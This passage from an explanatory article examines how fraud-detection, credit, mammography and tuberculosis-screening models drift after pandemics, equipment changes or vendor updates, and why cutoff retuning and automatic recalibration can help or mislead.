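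The pandemic may also have made the recorded outcomes less reliable. Visa cites a newspaper report that US cardholders were disputing payments two to three times as often as before. It warns that some customers would dispute purchases they had made themselves, because they were short of money, regretted the purchase or didn't recognise the merchant's name. If a bank counts every dispute as fraud, it will think its model missed frauds that never happened. FICO's *COVID-19 Checklist for Banks* describes a similar problem with loans, where it had become harder to tell borrowers who never meant to repay from those who had lost their income.

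A more basic difficulty is that a bank may not be able to tell whether a payment it blocked was a fraud or a legitimate sale. Frauds that the bank approves usually come to light when cardholders dispute them, but a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute. The bank may learn the truth if the customer answers a text message or a phone call. Banks therefore have more trouble finding their false alarms than their misses, which is the reverse of the problem in hospitals.

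Manapat's solution is to let through a small random share of the payments that the model would block. In his example, the model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with a score above 50. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is therefore about 80%, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, so sensitivity is about 89%.

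The sample lets through 4,000 frauds that the company could have stopped. The company can reduce that number by letting through more payments just above the cutoff and very few with the highest scores, then weighting each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through. The sample also helps the company reset its cutoff. To decide whether to raise it from 50 to 62, the company needs to know how many payments with scores in between are fraudulent, and it can't learn this if it blocks them all.

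*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats an estimate as merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome, but as biased if the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Random sampling removes the bias but not the delay, so even a random sample only describes the past.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that the current error rate cannot be guaranteed from the available records alone. Recent automatic decisions whose outcomes are still unknown could all be right or all be wrong, and the records would look the same. Deng therefore has the bank state in advance how fast its error rate could change, multiply that by the average age of its evidence, and add the result to a cautious estimate of the error rate. If the evidence is two months old on average and the bank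 assumes a change of at most half a percentage point a month, it adds one percentage point. If the total exceeds the bank's limit, people review the payments instead of the software deciding alone. A bank that based its assumption on the calm years before 2020 would probably have added too little in March 2020.

### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report the answers of 26 banks, 17 of them British, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks, or about nine, said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance.

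The authors think the likely reason is that rising unemployment, mortgage forbearance (which lets borrowers postpone or reduce payments) and other large economic changes made it necessary to recalibrate models, including traditional ones. The Bank of England's shorter article, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), instead attributes the decline to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or historical predictors. If that is right, some banks may have needed to retrain their models, not just recalibrate them. The survey included no question about causes, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

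Bholat and colleagues caution that the answers don't show how large the effects were beyond "small" or "large", or how they affected the banks' finances. The performance question also covered all of a bank's existing applications together, so a bank with a failing fraud score and one with a slightly worse marketing model could have given the same answer. A bank could report a decline only if it had noticed one, which is a particular concern with purchased models. Bholat and colleagues say these can be harder for a bank to understand and monitor because the detailed knowledge is outside the bank.

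The survey covers a far larger part of its industry than the study of 24 hospitals did, but it counts banks' opinions rather than alerts, which the hospital study counted. It is evidence that the problem was common, but it doesn't help estimate how many customers were affected.

### Payment holidays and missing defaults

A credit model estimates the risk that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed. *DriftSurf* (2020) points out that lockdowns left millions of people temporarily unemployed, with more debt and lower savings. A model from before the lockdowns would rate these people as high risk, even those who would soon be back at work. The paper presents this as an illustration and has no loan data to show how often it happened. Its proposed method adapts to such changes automatically and logs every change of model so that people can later check whether it was justified.

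Refused applicants are the credit equivalent of blocked payments, since a lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The British government's Bounce Back Loans for businesses were an exception, because the state guaranteed the whole loan and lenders did not assess creditworthiness. Lenders will therefore see outcomes for some firms that their usual cutoffs would have excluded. But firms that seek an emergency loan during a lockdown are not typical borrowers.

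During a payment holiday, the borrower pays nothing and the lender doesn't record a missed payment, so lenders lost outcome data even for borrowers they had accepted. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default. A downturn raises the number who can't pay to 500, but 350 of them take a holiday, so the records show only 150 defaults. A lender that recalibrated the model to these records would halve the predicted risks, although they should have risen by two thirds.

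Some of the 350 will recover and never default because the holiday prevented it. The rest may default after the holiday ends, perhaps when the economy is already improving, and a model trained on the dates of default would link their defaults to the wrong economic conditions. Lenders can't solve this just by counting every holiday as a default, because some people took one as a precaution. Leaving out everyone who took a holiday would also remove many borrowers who were in real difficulty.

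## Observed deployments: new equipment and new software versions

Hospitals and banks knew in March 2020 that conditions had changed. But when a technician updates an X-ray machine or a vendor releases a new version of a model, the patients stay the same, and the people who rely on the scores may not hear of the change. Breast and tuberculosis screening offer good evidence of what happens at a fixed cutoff after such updates.

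In British breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The share of women they recall, or recall rate, is their flag rate. Researchers in Aberdeen ran commercial software called Mia on 55,916 examinations that a Scottish screening service had carried out from 2016 to 2019, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care. The vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the cutoff in advance at a score of 0.11. At that cutoff, Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5%.

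Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so most of the trouble came from where the cutoff was set. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older mammography machine from the same manufacturer, but had not evaluated it on the machine model used in Scotland. The researchers gave the company 16,204 of the examinations, which it used to calculate a new cutoff of 0.29.

The recall rate still wasn't stable, jumping on four of the five machines from 8–13% a month to 24–39%. The researchers checked the image files, which record how a machine made each image, and found that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The machines received the update at different times, so a change in the women screened is an unlikely explanation. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range. Kheiron then calculated a separate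 cutoff for each version of the machine software. The table shows the results for 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set the cutoffs.

| | Cutoff | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, out of 303 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cutoff | 0.11 | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, new cutoffs | 0.27 before the update, 0.43 after | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | none | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

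Compared with the preset cutoff, the new ones would have avoided about 760 false recalls for each additional cancer missed. A recall rate of 13% is still above the British limit of 9%, but that limit applies to the final decision after two readers, not to a single reader. The researchers doubt that many screening centres have the data and expertise to make such adjustments themselves.

### Retuning in London

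*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a live deployment in which the researchers moved a cutoff. Google's mammography software scored 9,266 women at 12 sites of two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The software did not influence the human readers, so its recall rates are those it would have produced in real use.

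The researchers wanted to know whether the software could replace the second reader. When two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, a panel arbitrates, which takes about five times as long as an ordinary reading. Software that recalls too many healthy women therefore creates work even if the panel dismisses all those recalls. In an earlier part of the study, which used old mammograms, replacing the second reader with the software would have cut total reading time by 32% but increased the number of arbitration readings by 60%.

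The team, which included Google researchers and hospital staff, used images from around 2016 to set a starting cutoff for each service. It reviewed the results after about two weeks and moved both cutoffs.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original cutoff | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new cutoff | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

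In choosing the new cutoffs, the team aimed to keep the software's recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. After the change, the software's recall rate at service 1 was exactly at the 2-point limit. At service 2 it was 5.3 points above the human readers' rate, a smaller gap than before the change but still over the limit.

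The team used recall rates because it did not yet know which women had cancer. Cancers that appear between screening rounds can take up to three years to be found. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole study, and by calculation fewer than 30 of them were among the 3,678 women scored at the original cutoffs, which is too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

Comparing the software's recall rate with the human readers' helps to distinguish a rise in cancer from a change in the images. If cancer had become more common, the human readers would also have recalled more women, so a large gap suggests that the cause is the software or its inputs. Unlike a constant flag rate, the rate this rule permits can rise and fall with the human readers' rate.

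The weakness of this test is that human readers change too. Between the two periods, the first reader's recall rate at service 1 rose from 3.8% to 4.7%, which raised the software's limit from 5.8% to 6.7%. Without that rise, the new cutoff would have failed. Kelly and colleagues also report that the human readers, especially at service 2, recalled fewer healthy women than readers in the older data. Part of the gap at service 2 may therefore come from this change in the readers and not from worse software.

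Although the scores had shifted, the software appears to have ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had before. Its AUROC, calculated for individual breasts, was 0.98 in both the old data and the live deployment. The live figure is based on 73 cancers and about eight weeks of screening, and it excludes cancers that screening missed.

New machines probably caused some of the shift. In the old data, the software recalled 6.3% of women examined on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those examined on its successor, the model the Scottish service used. Two products from different vendors therefore both recalled too many women on images from the newer machine. Kelly and colleagues also point to the human readers' behaviour and a different mix of cases. Recall rates varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to spot.

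### One cutoff for three machines

A programme that owns several kinds of machine can have this problem even if nobody replaces or updates anything. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran software from the company iCAD on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The software gives each examination a score of up to 100. The researchers looked for the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together, where it was 23, and then for each machine model.

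Using that criterion implies judging a missed cancer to be about 173 times as bad as a false flag. There were 130 cancers and 22,543 examinations without cancer, so catching one more cancer raises sensitivity by 1/130, while one more false flag lowers specificity by 1/22,543.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate at a cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity at a cutoff of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
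| Cutoff for each machine | 37 | 30 | 16 | |
| Flag rate at that cutoff | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity at that cutoff | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity without the software | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 88.5% |

Differences between the women screened do not seem to explain the low scores on the Philips machine. Radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on that machine and 5.3 on the Siemens machine. After adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics, the average score on the Philips machine was still about 10 points lower than on the others. The programme could not have told from an overall flag rate of 18.6% that the software was missing a third of the cancers on one machine.

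Separate cutoffs reduced total flags by almost a third and slightly raised sensitivity. But on the Philips machine, the software still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while radiologists had missed 2 on the same images. A lower cutoff would have caught more cancers, but the additional false flags would have outweighed the gain by the researchers' criterion.

The 77.1% estimate is based on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms they had used to choose them, which tends to make cutoffs look better than they are. They suspect that iCAD trained the software on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing could also be responsible.

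The product's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed. Blum and colleagues conclude that some programmes may have to stop using the software on certain machines. With the Philips examinations excluded, the software with separate cutoffs would have found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 4.85 that radiologists found. The software's figure assumes that doctors would recall every flagged woman and find every flagged cancer.

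Separate cutoffs also make scores harder to interpret. The median score for cancers found by screening was 28 on the Philips machine and 75 on the Siemens machine. A radiologist used to Siemens scores might dismiss a 28 from the Philips machine as harmless.

A national programme would need many such cutoffs. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected technical data from 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom. They found seven models, each running two to seven software versions, for a total of 36 combinations. Image processing settings also varied, and one centre's machine had settings found on no other machine in the audit. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard level. Some of these differences won't affect scores, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

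The image files record most of these settings, so a programme could automatically check for changes to a machine's software and warn staff. Manufacturers store the image processing details in different places, which makes the check harder to build. In Scotland, such a check could have flagged the update on the day it happened, without any outcome data.

### When a vendor's update changes the score

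A new version of the model can have the same effect. Tuberculosis programmes often take a chest X-ray of everyone who comes for screening, and software scores it for signs of the disease. People who score above the cutoff give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software in 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. Vendors often update their products, usually without changing the name.

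One of these products is CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging. It gives scores from 0 to 100, and a new version comes out about once a year. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran versions 5, 6 and 7 on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The table shows the results a cutoff of 40 would have given in each version.

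| Version | AUROC | Share of people sent for a test | Share of confirmed cases missed | Cutoff that matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 27.0% | 20.2% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 45.9% | 11.1% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 10.3% | 33.3% | 20 |

All three versions ranked people about equally well. But a programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its cutoff of 40 would have missed 33 cases instead of 11. It would have needed about 1,020 tests instead of 4,550, which a manager could easily have mistaken for an improvement in efficiency. The real number of missed cases is unknown, because people without symptoms gave sputum only if their version 5 score was above 25.

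Two studies compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB, and the cutoff fell by very different amounts in each, so no fixed conversion from old scores to new ones would have helped. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, used 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, used 6,524 from South Africa and Lesotho.

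| Place | Aim | Cutoff in version 6 | Cutoff in version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | 90% sensitivity | 62 | 50 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | 90% sensitivity | 52 | about 21 |
| Rural South Africa | match a radiologist (81% sensitivity) | 47 | 20 |

The people studied also differed. Everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, and private doctors had referred most of them, whereas Fehr and colleagues studied residents who came to a mobile camp. Patients with symptoms often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray, so the spectrum effect may explain part of the difference.

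Version 7's scores also seem to depend more on the X-ray machine. Across five types of machine, Nzimande and colleagues found that the cutoff needed for 90% sensitivity ranged only from 51 to 54 in version 6, but from 7 to 39 in version 7. Some of this spread may come from chance, since one machine had imaged only 17 people with tuberculosis, or from differences between the populations the machines served. Version 7 was still better at ranking people, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.83 for version 6, so an update can improve a model overall while making a shared cutoff less safe.

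Other vendors' updates had different effects. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a South Korean product on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. At the old cutoff of 0.217, sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4%, but specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. The new version would have sent 570 more people for a test and found 17 more cases, or about 34 tests for each additional case, compared with about six tests per case for the old version.

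With a new cutoff of 0.480, sensitivity returned to 90.4% and specificity to 43.2%, not significantly different from the old version. The update had raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain was mostly at cutoffs too high for screening, where the software would miss at least a quarter of cases. The programme would therefore have had to retune the cutoff just to keep the screening performance it already had.

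The cutoff for qXR, an Indian product, needed almost no adjustment. In the Dhaka sample, the cutoff for 90% sensitivity moved only from 61 to 60 between versions 2 and 3, while specificity at that sensitivity rose from 67% to 74%. CAD4TB's update required a lower cutoff, Lunit's a higher one and qXR's nearly the same one, so users can't tell from a version number how the cutoff will need to change.

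An update can change who gets flagged even if it leaves the flag rate unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the mammography product Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The old version gave 10.1% of examinations the top score of 10, and the new one gave it to 10.7%. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share with a top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among these cancers, 58 gained a top score, but 11 lost theirs.

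The results were less favourable for the 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. With the new version, 23 of these gained a top score and 24 lost it, so the total fell by one. Software could add most for these cancers, because the radiologists had not found them at screening. A programme that checked only the flag rate, or even the total number of cancers flagged, would not have seen that the new version missed cancers in different women.

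### Who knows what changed

In 2023, Fehr and colleagues called for regulation requiring vendors to explain what had changed between versions and how users should adapt. Vendors had treated this information as a trade secret. Without it, a programme can't tell whether an update only makes the software faster or changes the meaning of every score. Fehr and colleagues also wanted the WHO and regulators to make continued auditing of new versions a condition of authorisation.

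Creswell, Vo and colleagues describe an unclear division of labour in *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (2023). Some products come with a default cutoff, which users can change together with the manufacturer, while others leave the choice entirely to the user. Most vendors prefer to run the software on remote servers, partly because it is easier to upgrade there. This could also let vendors install a new version before the programme has tested it.

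The WHO's tropical disease research programme has published a method for choosing a local cutoff. A screening programme tests people as planned but does not act on the scores until it has enough confirmed cases to compare cutoffs. Creswell and colleagues consider such studies impractical for many screening programmes, which would also have to repeat them whenever the software or the population changed. Because CAD4TB is updated every year, programmes using it would have to do this research almost continuously.

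*Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) argues that programmes should treat a software update like a change to a medical treatment, by locking the version in use, running the new one in the background without acting on its results, setting a new cutoff and planning how to return to the old version. This takes less work than a full study if the programme has kept its old X-rays and test results, because it can run the new version on those first. Regulators' predetermined change plans could settle some of these steps in advance.

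### How a Manila programme chose its cutoff

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the city's health department screened people there with an X-ray truck. Before the two organizations introduced CAD4TB version 7 in late 2022, radiologists at the site sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a laboratory test.

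The team ran those 641 X-rays through the software and sorted the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a cutoff of 27 would have sent about as many people for a test as the radiologists had. This calculation needs no outcome data. The team chose 25 as a precaution and planned to raise it if necessary.

The laboratory could handle 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the flag rate had to stay below about 35% for the laboratory to keep up. The rate was 37.5% in the first two weeks, and the team raised the cutoff to 28 based on data from only 88 people. The charity also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians, so the number of cases it could find was not limited by the existing laboratory's capacity.

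After nearly eight months, the team had enough test results to look at people just above the cutoff. Among people with scores from 28 to 31, seven of 473 tests were positive, or one in 68. For scores from 32 to 35, 12 of 347 were positive, or one in 29. The team raised the cutoff to 32, in effect deciding that finding one case was worth 29 tests but not 68. This comes close to the constant-risk rule, because the share of positive tests just above a cutoff estimates the risk at the cutoff.

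The team calculated that a cutoff of 32 would have saved 402 tests in the preceding months and missed seven of 340 confirmed cases. The manufacturer's recommended cutoff for this version, 60, would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter of the total, which the team considered unacceptable. These figures include only cases with scores of at least 28, so they can't show how many people with lower scores had tuberculosis.

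After the change, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, although the higher cutoff should have lowered it by only about 0.1 percentage points. The flag rate also fell to 24.7%, compared with the roughly 27% expected from the earlier scores, so the people who came later may have been somewhat healthier. Some of the decline may also have been due to chance. Anyone who judged the new cutoff only by the number of cases found could easily have attributed the whole decline to it.

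Carnimeo and colleagues report that staff at first resisted a less sensitive cutoff but accepted it after seeing how few positive tests came from the lowest scores. They also report that being able to adjust the cutoff increased staff's trust in the software. Staff valued having a radiologist who could overrule a low score and send the patient for a test.

### When a new cutoff is enough

A new cutoff can correct a shift that moves the scores but keeps cases in roughly the same order. The London deployment and the Lunit update both involved shifts of this kind. Kelly and colleagues expect that retuning can compensate for moderate drift, while large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining, but they give no figure separating the two.

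Institutions can tell whether retuning the cutoff is enough by checking how the software performs at its best cutoff, separately for each machine and each important group of patients. It is enough if the software does about as well at that cutoff as the previous version or the human readers did on the same images. The software did not do that well on the Swiss programme's Philips machine, so the remaining options were to retrain the model or stop using it on those images.

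Patients who have had tuberculosis before pose a similar problem, because the disease and its treatment leave changes in the lungs. In the study by Nzimande and colleagues, CAD4TB version 6 had an AUROC of only 0.68 for these patients, compared with 0.87 for everyone else. Version 7 raised the AUROC for this group to 0.76, and Lunit's update raised it from 0.67 to 0.73 in Vietnam. The new versions made gains that no change of cutoff could have produced, but both products still did worse in this group than in others.

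This check requires outcome data. Tuberculosis programmes soon get laboratory results for the people they flag, but breast screening services may wait years to learn about missed cancers. Until then, a retuned system can appear to work well when it doesn't. At its own cutoff, the Philips machine had a flag rate of 8.4%, the lowest of the three, and staff who saw only that number might have thought it was the best machine. Services can shorten the wait by first comparing the software with human readers on cancers that screening has already found, as the London team did.

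Withdrawing the software is easiest where people can take over. A breast screening service can give the second reading back to a human, though this takes staff time. Many tuberculosis programmes adopted the software because they had nobody to read the X-rays. According to Creswell and colleagues, Adamawa State in Nigeria had two certified radiologists in its public sector in 2022 for about 4.5 million people. If an update goes wrong there, the realistic alternative is to return to the previous version and its cutoff, which is possible only if the vendor still provides that version and someone has recorded the cutoff.

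## Arguments and simulations against automatic recalibration

An institution could have software recalibrate a model whenever its predictions diverge from the recorded outcomes. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Against reflexive recalibration*. They define reflexive recalibration as any mathematical adjustment made because a model is miscalibrated, without considering the cause.

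Researchers also do this by hand. The Framingham model of heart disease risk, developed on a mostly white population, overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who found this replaced the model's average values with those of each group, but did not discuss why the predictions were wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that changing the intercept for one ethnic group amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which statisticians usually avoid unless they have a strong causal reason.

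### Two hospitals and five explanations

In the main example, Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B tests the model, finds it miscalibrated and adjusts it to match its own records. The miscalibration arises because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. The table shows whether the original or the adjusted model is better in five possible situations.

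| Situation | Better model at Hospital B | Better model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A's method is typical, B's is unusual | adjusted | original |
| B's method is typical, A's is unusual | adjusted | adjusted |
| Both methods are common | adjusted | depends on each hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | adjusted | original, adjusted or a third model, depending on the method |
| A's method is typical, and B is about to adopt it | original | original |

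To see how the last situation does harm, suppose B's pathologists give tumours higher grades than A's. The original model predicts a 20% risk for a group of B's patients, but the cancer returns in only 12%, so Hospital B lowers the prediction to 12%. It then adopts A's grading. Patients with the same grade now have a real risk of 20%, but the adjusted model still predicts 12%. If doctors offer chemotherapy at a risk of 15%, they will not offer it to these patients.

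Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that using the adjusted model would do outright harm in the first and last situations and give worse results than necessary in the third and fourth. But in the first four, the adjusted model still suits Hospital B itself as long as its pathologists keep their method. The argument is therefore stronger against sharing an adjusted model with other hospitals than against adjusting one for local use and rechecking it when something changes.

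The right correction can also depend on why a model is miscalibrated. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer partly because it was developed with data from a research trial that recorded every patient's family history. Ordinary clinics tend to record only remarkable cases, such as a close relative with an aggressive cancer, so a recorded family history means a higher risk there. Correcting this requires a larger weight for family history, which a new intercept would not provide. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept, because the models were developed in a younger population in which the predictors worked differently.

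### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Recalibration can go wrong even if the model was accurate and nothing outside the hospital has changed. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year. Without treatment, 1,000 of them have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication and the other 9,000 have a 2% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly, and doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%. Treatment prevents three quarters of the complications, so 100 high-risk patients have one instead of 400.

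The records now suggest that high-risk patients have a risk of 10%. The calibration slope has fallen to 0.49, as if the predictions were too extreme. If the hospital recalibrates the slope and intercept every year on the previous year's data, this happens:

| Year | Predicted risk for the high-risk group | Do doctors treat them? | Complications in the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 280 |
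| 2 | 10% | no | 580 |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 280 |

The first recalibration causes 300 complications that the old model would have helped doctors prevent. Recalibrating only the intercept would be safer here, because the high-risk group's prediction would fall to 21% and doctors would still treat that group. But the prediction for everyone else would fall from a correct 2% to 0.8%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that each new model fits the latest data perfectly and that a higher score leads to stronger treatment. They prove that if treatment responds strongly to the score, repeated updates end up alternating between two predictions, as in the table, and that if it responds weakly enough, the predictions settle on a value that accounts for the effect of the treatment they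 lead to.

Repeated recalibration can also do harm when the predictions converge. Suppose the untreated risk is 40% and treatment removes a share of it equal to the predicted risk. A correct prediction of 40% leads to treatment that cuts the risk by 40%, to 24%. The next model therefore predicts 24%, which leads to weaker treatment and a risk of 30.4%. Further updates converge on 28.6%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated because predicted and observed risks match, but more patients have complications than under the original model, which seemed to overestimate risk.

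The underlying problem is that "risk" has two meanings. According to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), doctors are assumed to read a score as the risk under ordinary care without the score, but a model fitted to recent records estimates the risk after doctors have seen a score and perhaps acted on it.

Feedback can also make a wrong prediction look right. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of them will die, and retraining will reinforce the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients may mean it is helping them.

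### Simulations of the feedback

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this feedback with data from 130,000 patients in two US hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period and deployed it in the next. To represent successful treatment, they relabeled some correctly predicted deaths as survivals. They then retrained and recalibrated the model on the altered records, reset the cutoff to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

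When the model's flags prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, one retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained model would falsely flag 7,300 of every 10,000 survivors, up from 5,600. Results varied greatly between periods, so the average over all periods is probably a better guide. Average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when flags prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented half. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

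These losses may not come from successful treatment alone, because the simulation also turned 1% of correctly unflagged survivors into deaths to represent neglect of patients rated low-risk. If one patient in ten dies, this changes roughly as many records as preventing 5% of the predicted deaths. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, but the headline figures include the effect of neglect.

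A hospital can have the same problem with a model it has never used. In a second experiment, an existing model warned of kidney injury, which can lead to death. When half of its correct warnings prevented the injury, the training data for a new mortality model lost 185 of its 1,074 deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

Vaid and colleagues tried telling the model which patients had received treatment because of a flag, and tried removing those patients from the data, but these remedies helped only partly. For the retrained mortality model, they mostly restored a summary measure of precision, but not specificity. Both remedies also require a record of which flags staff acted on, which many hospitals don't keep.

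For the same reason, an unchanged model can appear to deteriorate and so trigger an unnecessary recalibration. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while its flags led to more treatment. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%.

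Their solution is to estimate how many outcomes treatment prevented and add them back. In the example with 10,000 patients, the model flags 10%, and only 10% of those flagged have a complication. Treatment prevented complications in 300 patients, or 3% of the total. Dividing 3% by the flag rate of 10% gives 30 percentage points, and adding these to the observed precision of 10% restores the true value of 40%.

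This correction recovered the true figures in the simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors usually treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't work for sepsis scores that update every 15 minutes.

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by withholding the score for a random group of patients, much as Stripe's method lets through some payments that it would normally block. In the same example, withholding it for 5% of patients would leave about 50 high-risk patients without a flag. If doctors treated none of them, about 20 would have complications instead of five, and the additional 15 or so would have been preventable. From these outcomes, the hospital could estimate the untreated risk at between roughly 26%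 and 54%, which is enough to reject the misleading 10%. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding scores ethically difficult once doctors rely on a model.

Models that detect an existing condition don't have this problem because, as Vaid and colleagues note, treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the data were collected. A woman with breast cancer still has it after the software flags her mammogram, so the London team could use screening results to check its new cutoffs without this bias. Most fraud scores have the problem in part, since blocking a payment doesn't change whether it was fraudulent but may prevent the bank from finding out.

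### Too few cases to tell drift from chance

Even without feedback, a hospital may adjust its model in response to chance. The number of true cases an auditor needs to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / 0.05²,

where s is the sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 80%, this gives 246 true cases. It gives 139 for a sensitivity of 90% and 385 for 50%. These figures count only true cases, so at a prevalence of 2% the auditor needs about 12,300 cases with known outcomes, and at 0.5% about 49,000.

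Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single value. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 true cases from before the change and another 290 from after it.

Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. If patients stay four days on average, even a full five-bed unit treats about 450 a year. If a tenth of them develop sepsis, the unit needs more than five years to collect 246 cases. By then, the model, patients and treatments may all have changed.

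Suppose each of the 5,000 hospitals has 50 true cases a year and uses a model whose sensitivity is always 80%. In any year, about 300 of them will measure a sensitivity of 70% or less by chance. If those hospitals lowered their cutoffs in response, they would get more false flags even though the model's sensitivity had not changed.

Small hospitals could pool their data, but only if the model behaves similarly in all of them. In the Swiss screening programme, the combined results hid a serious problem with one type of machine. Knowing the cause of a problem is useful even to hospitals that can't investigate on their own. If a large hospital discovers that a change in how clinics record family history has impaired a model, a small one can check whether its own clinics record it the same way, without collecting hundreds of cases.

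### The case for regular updating

Many statisticians recommend updating miscalibrated models, with good evidence that leaving a model alone can do harm. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, which became outdated quickly as heart surgery improved. The paper recommends updating a model over developing a new one because an update keeps what researchers learned from earlier data. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk, now update it every year.

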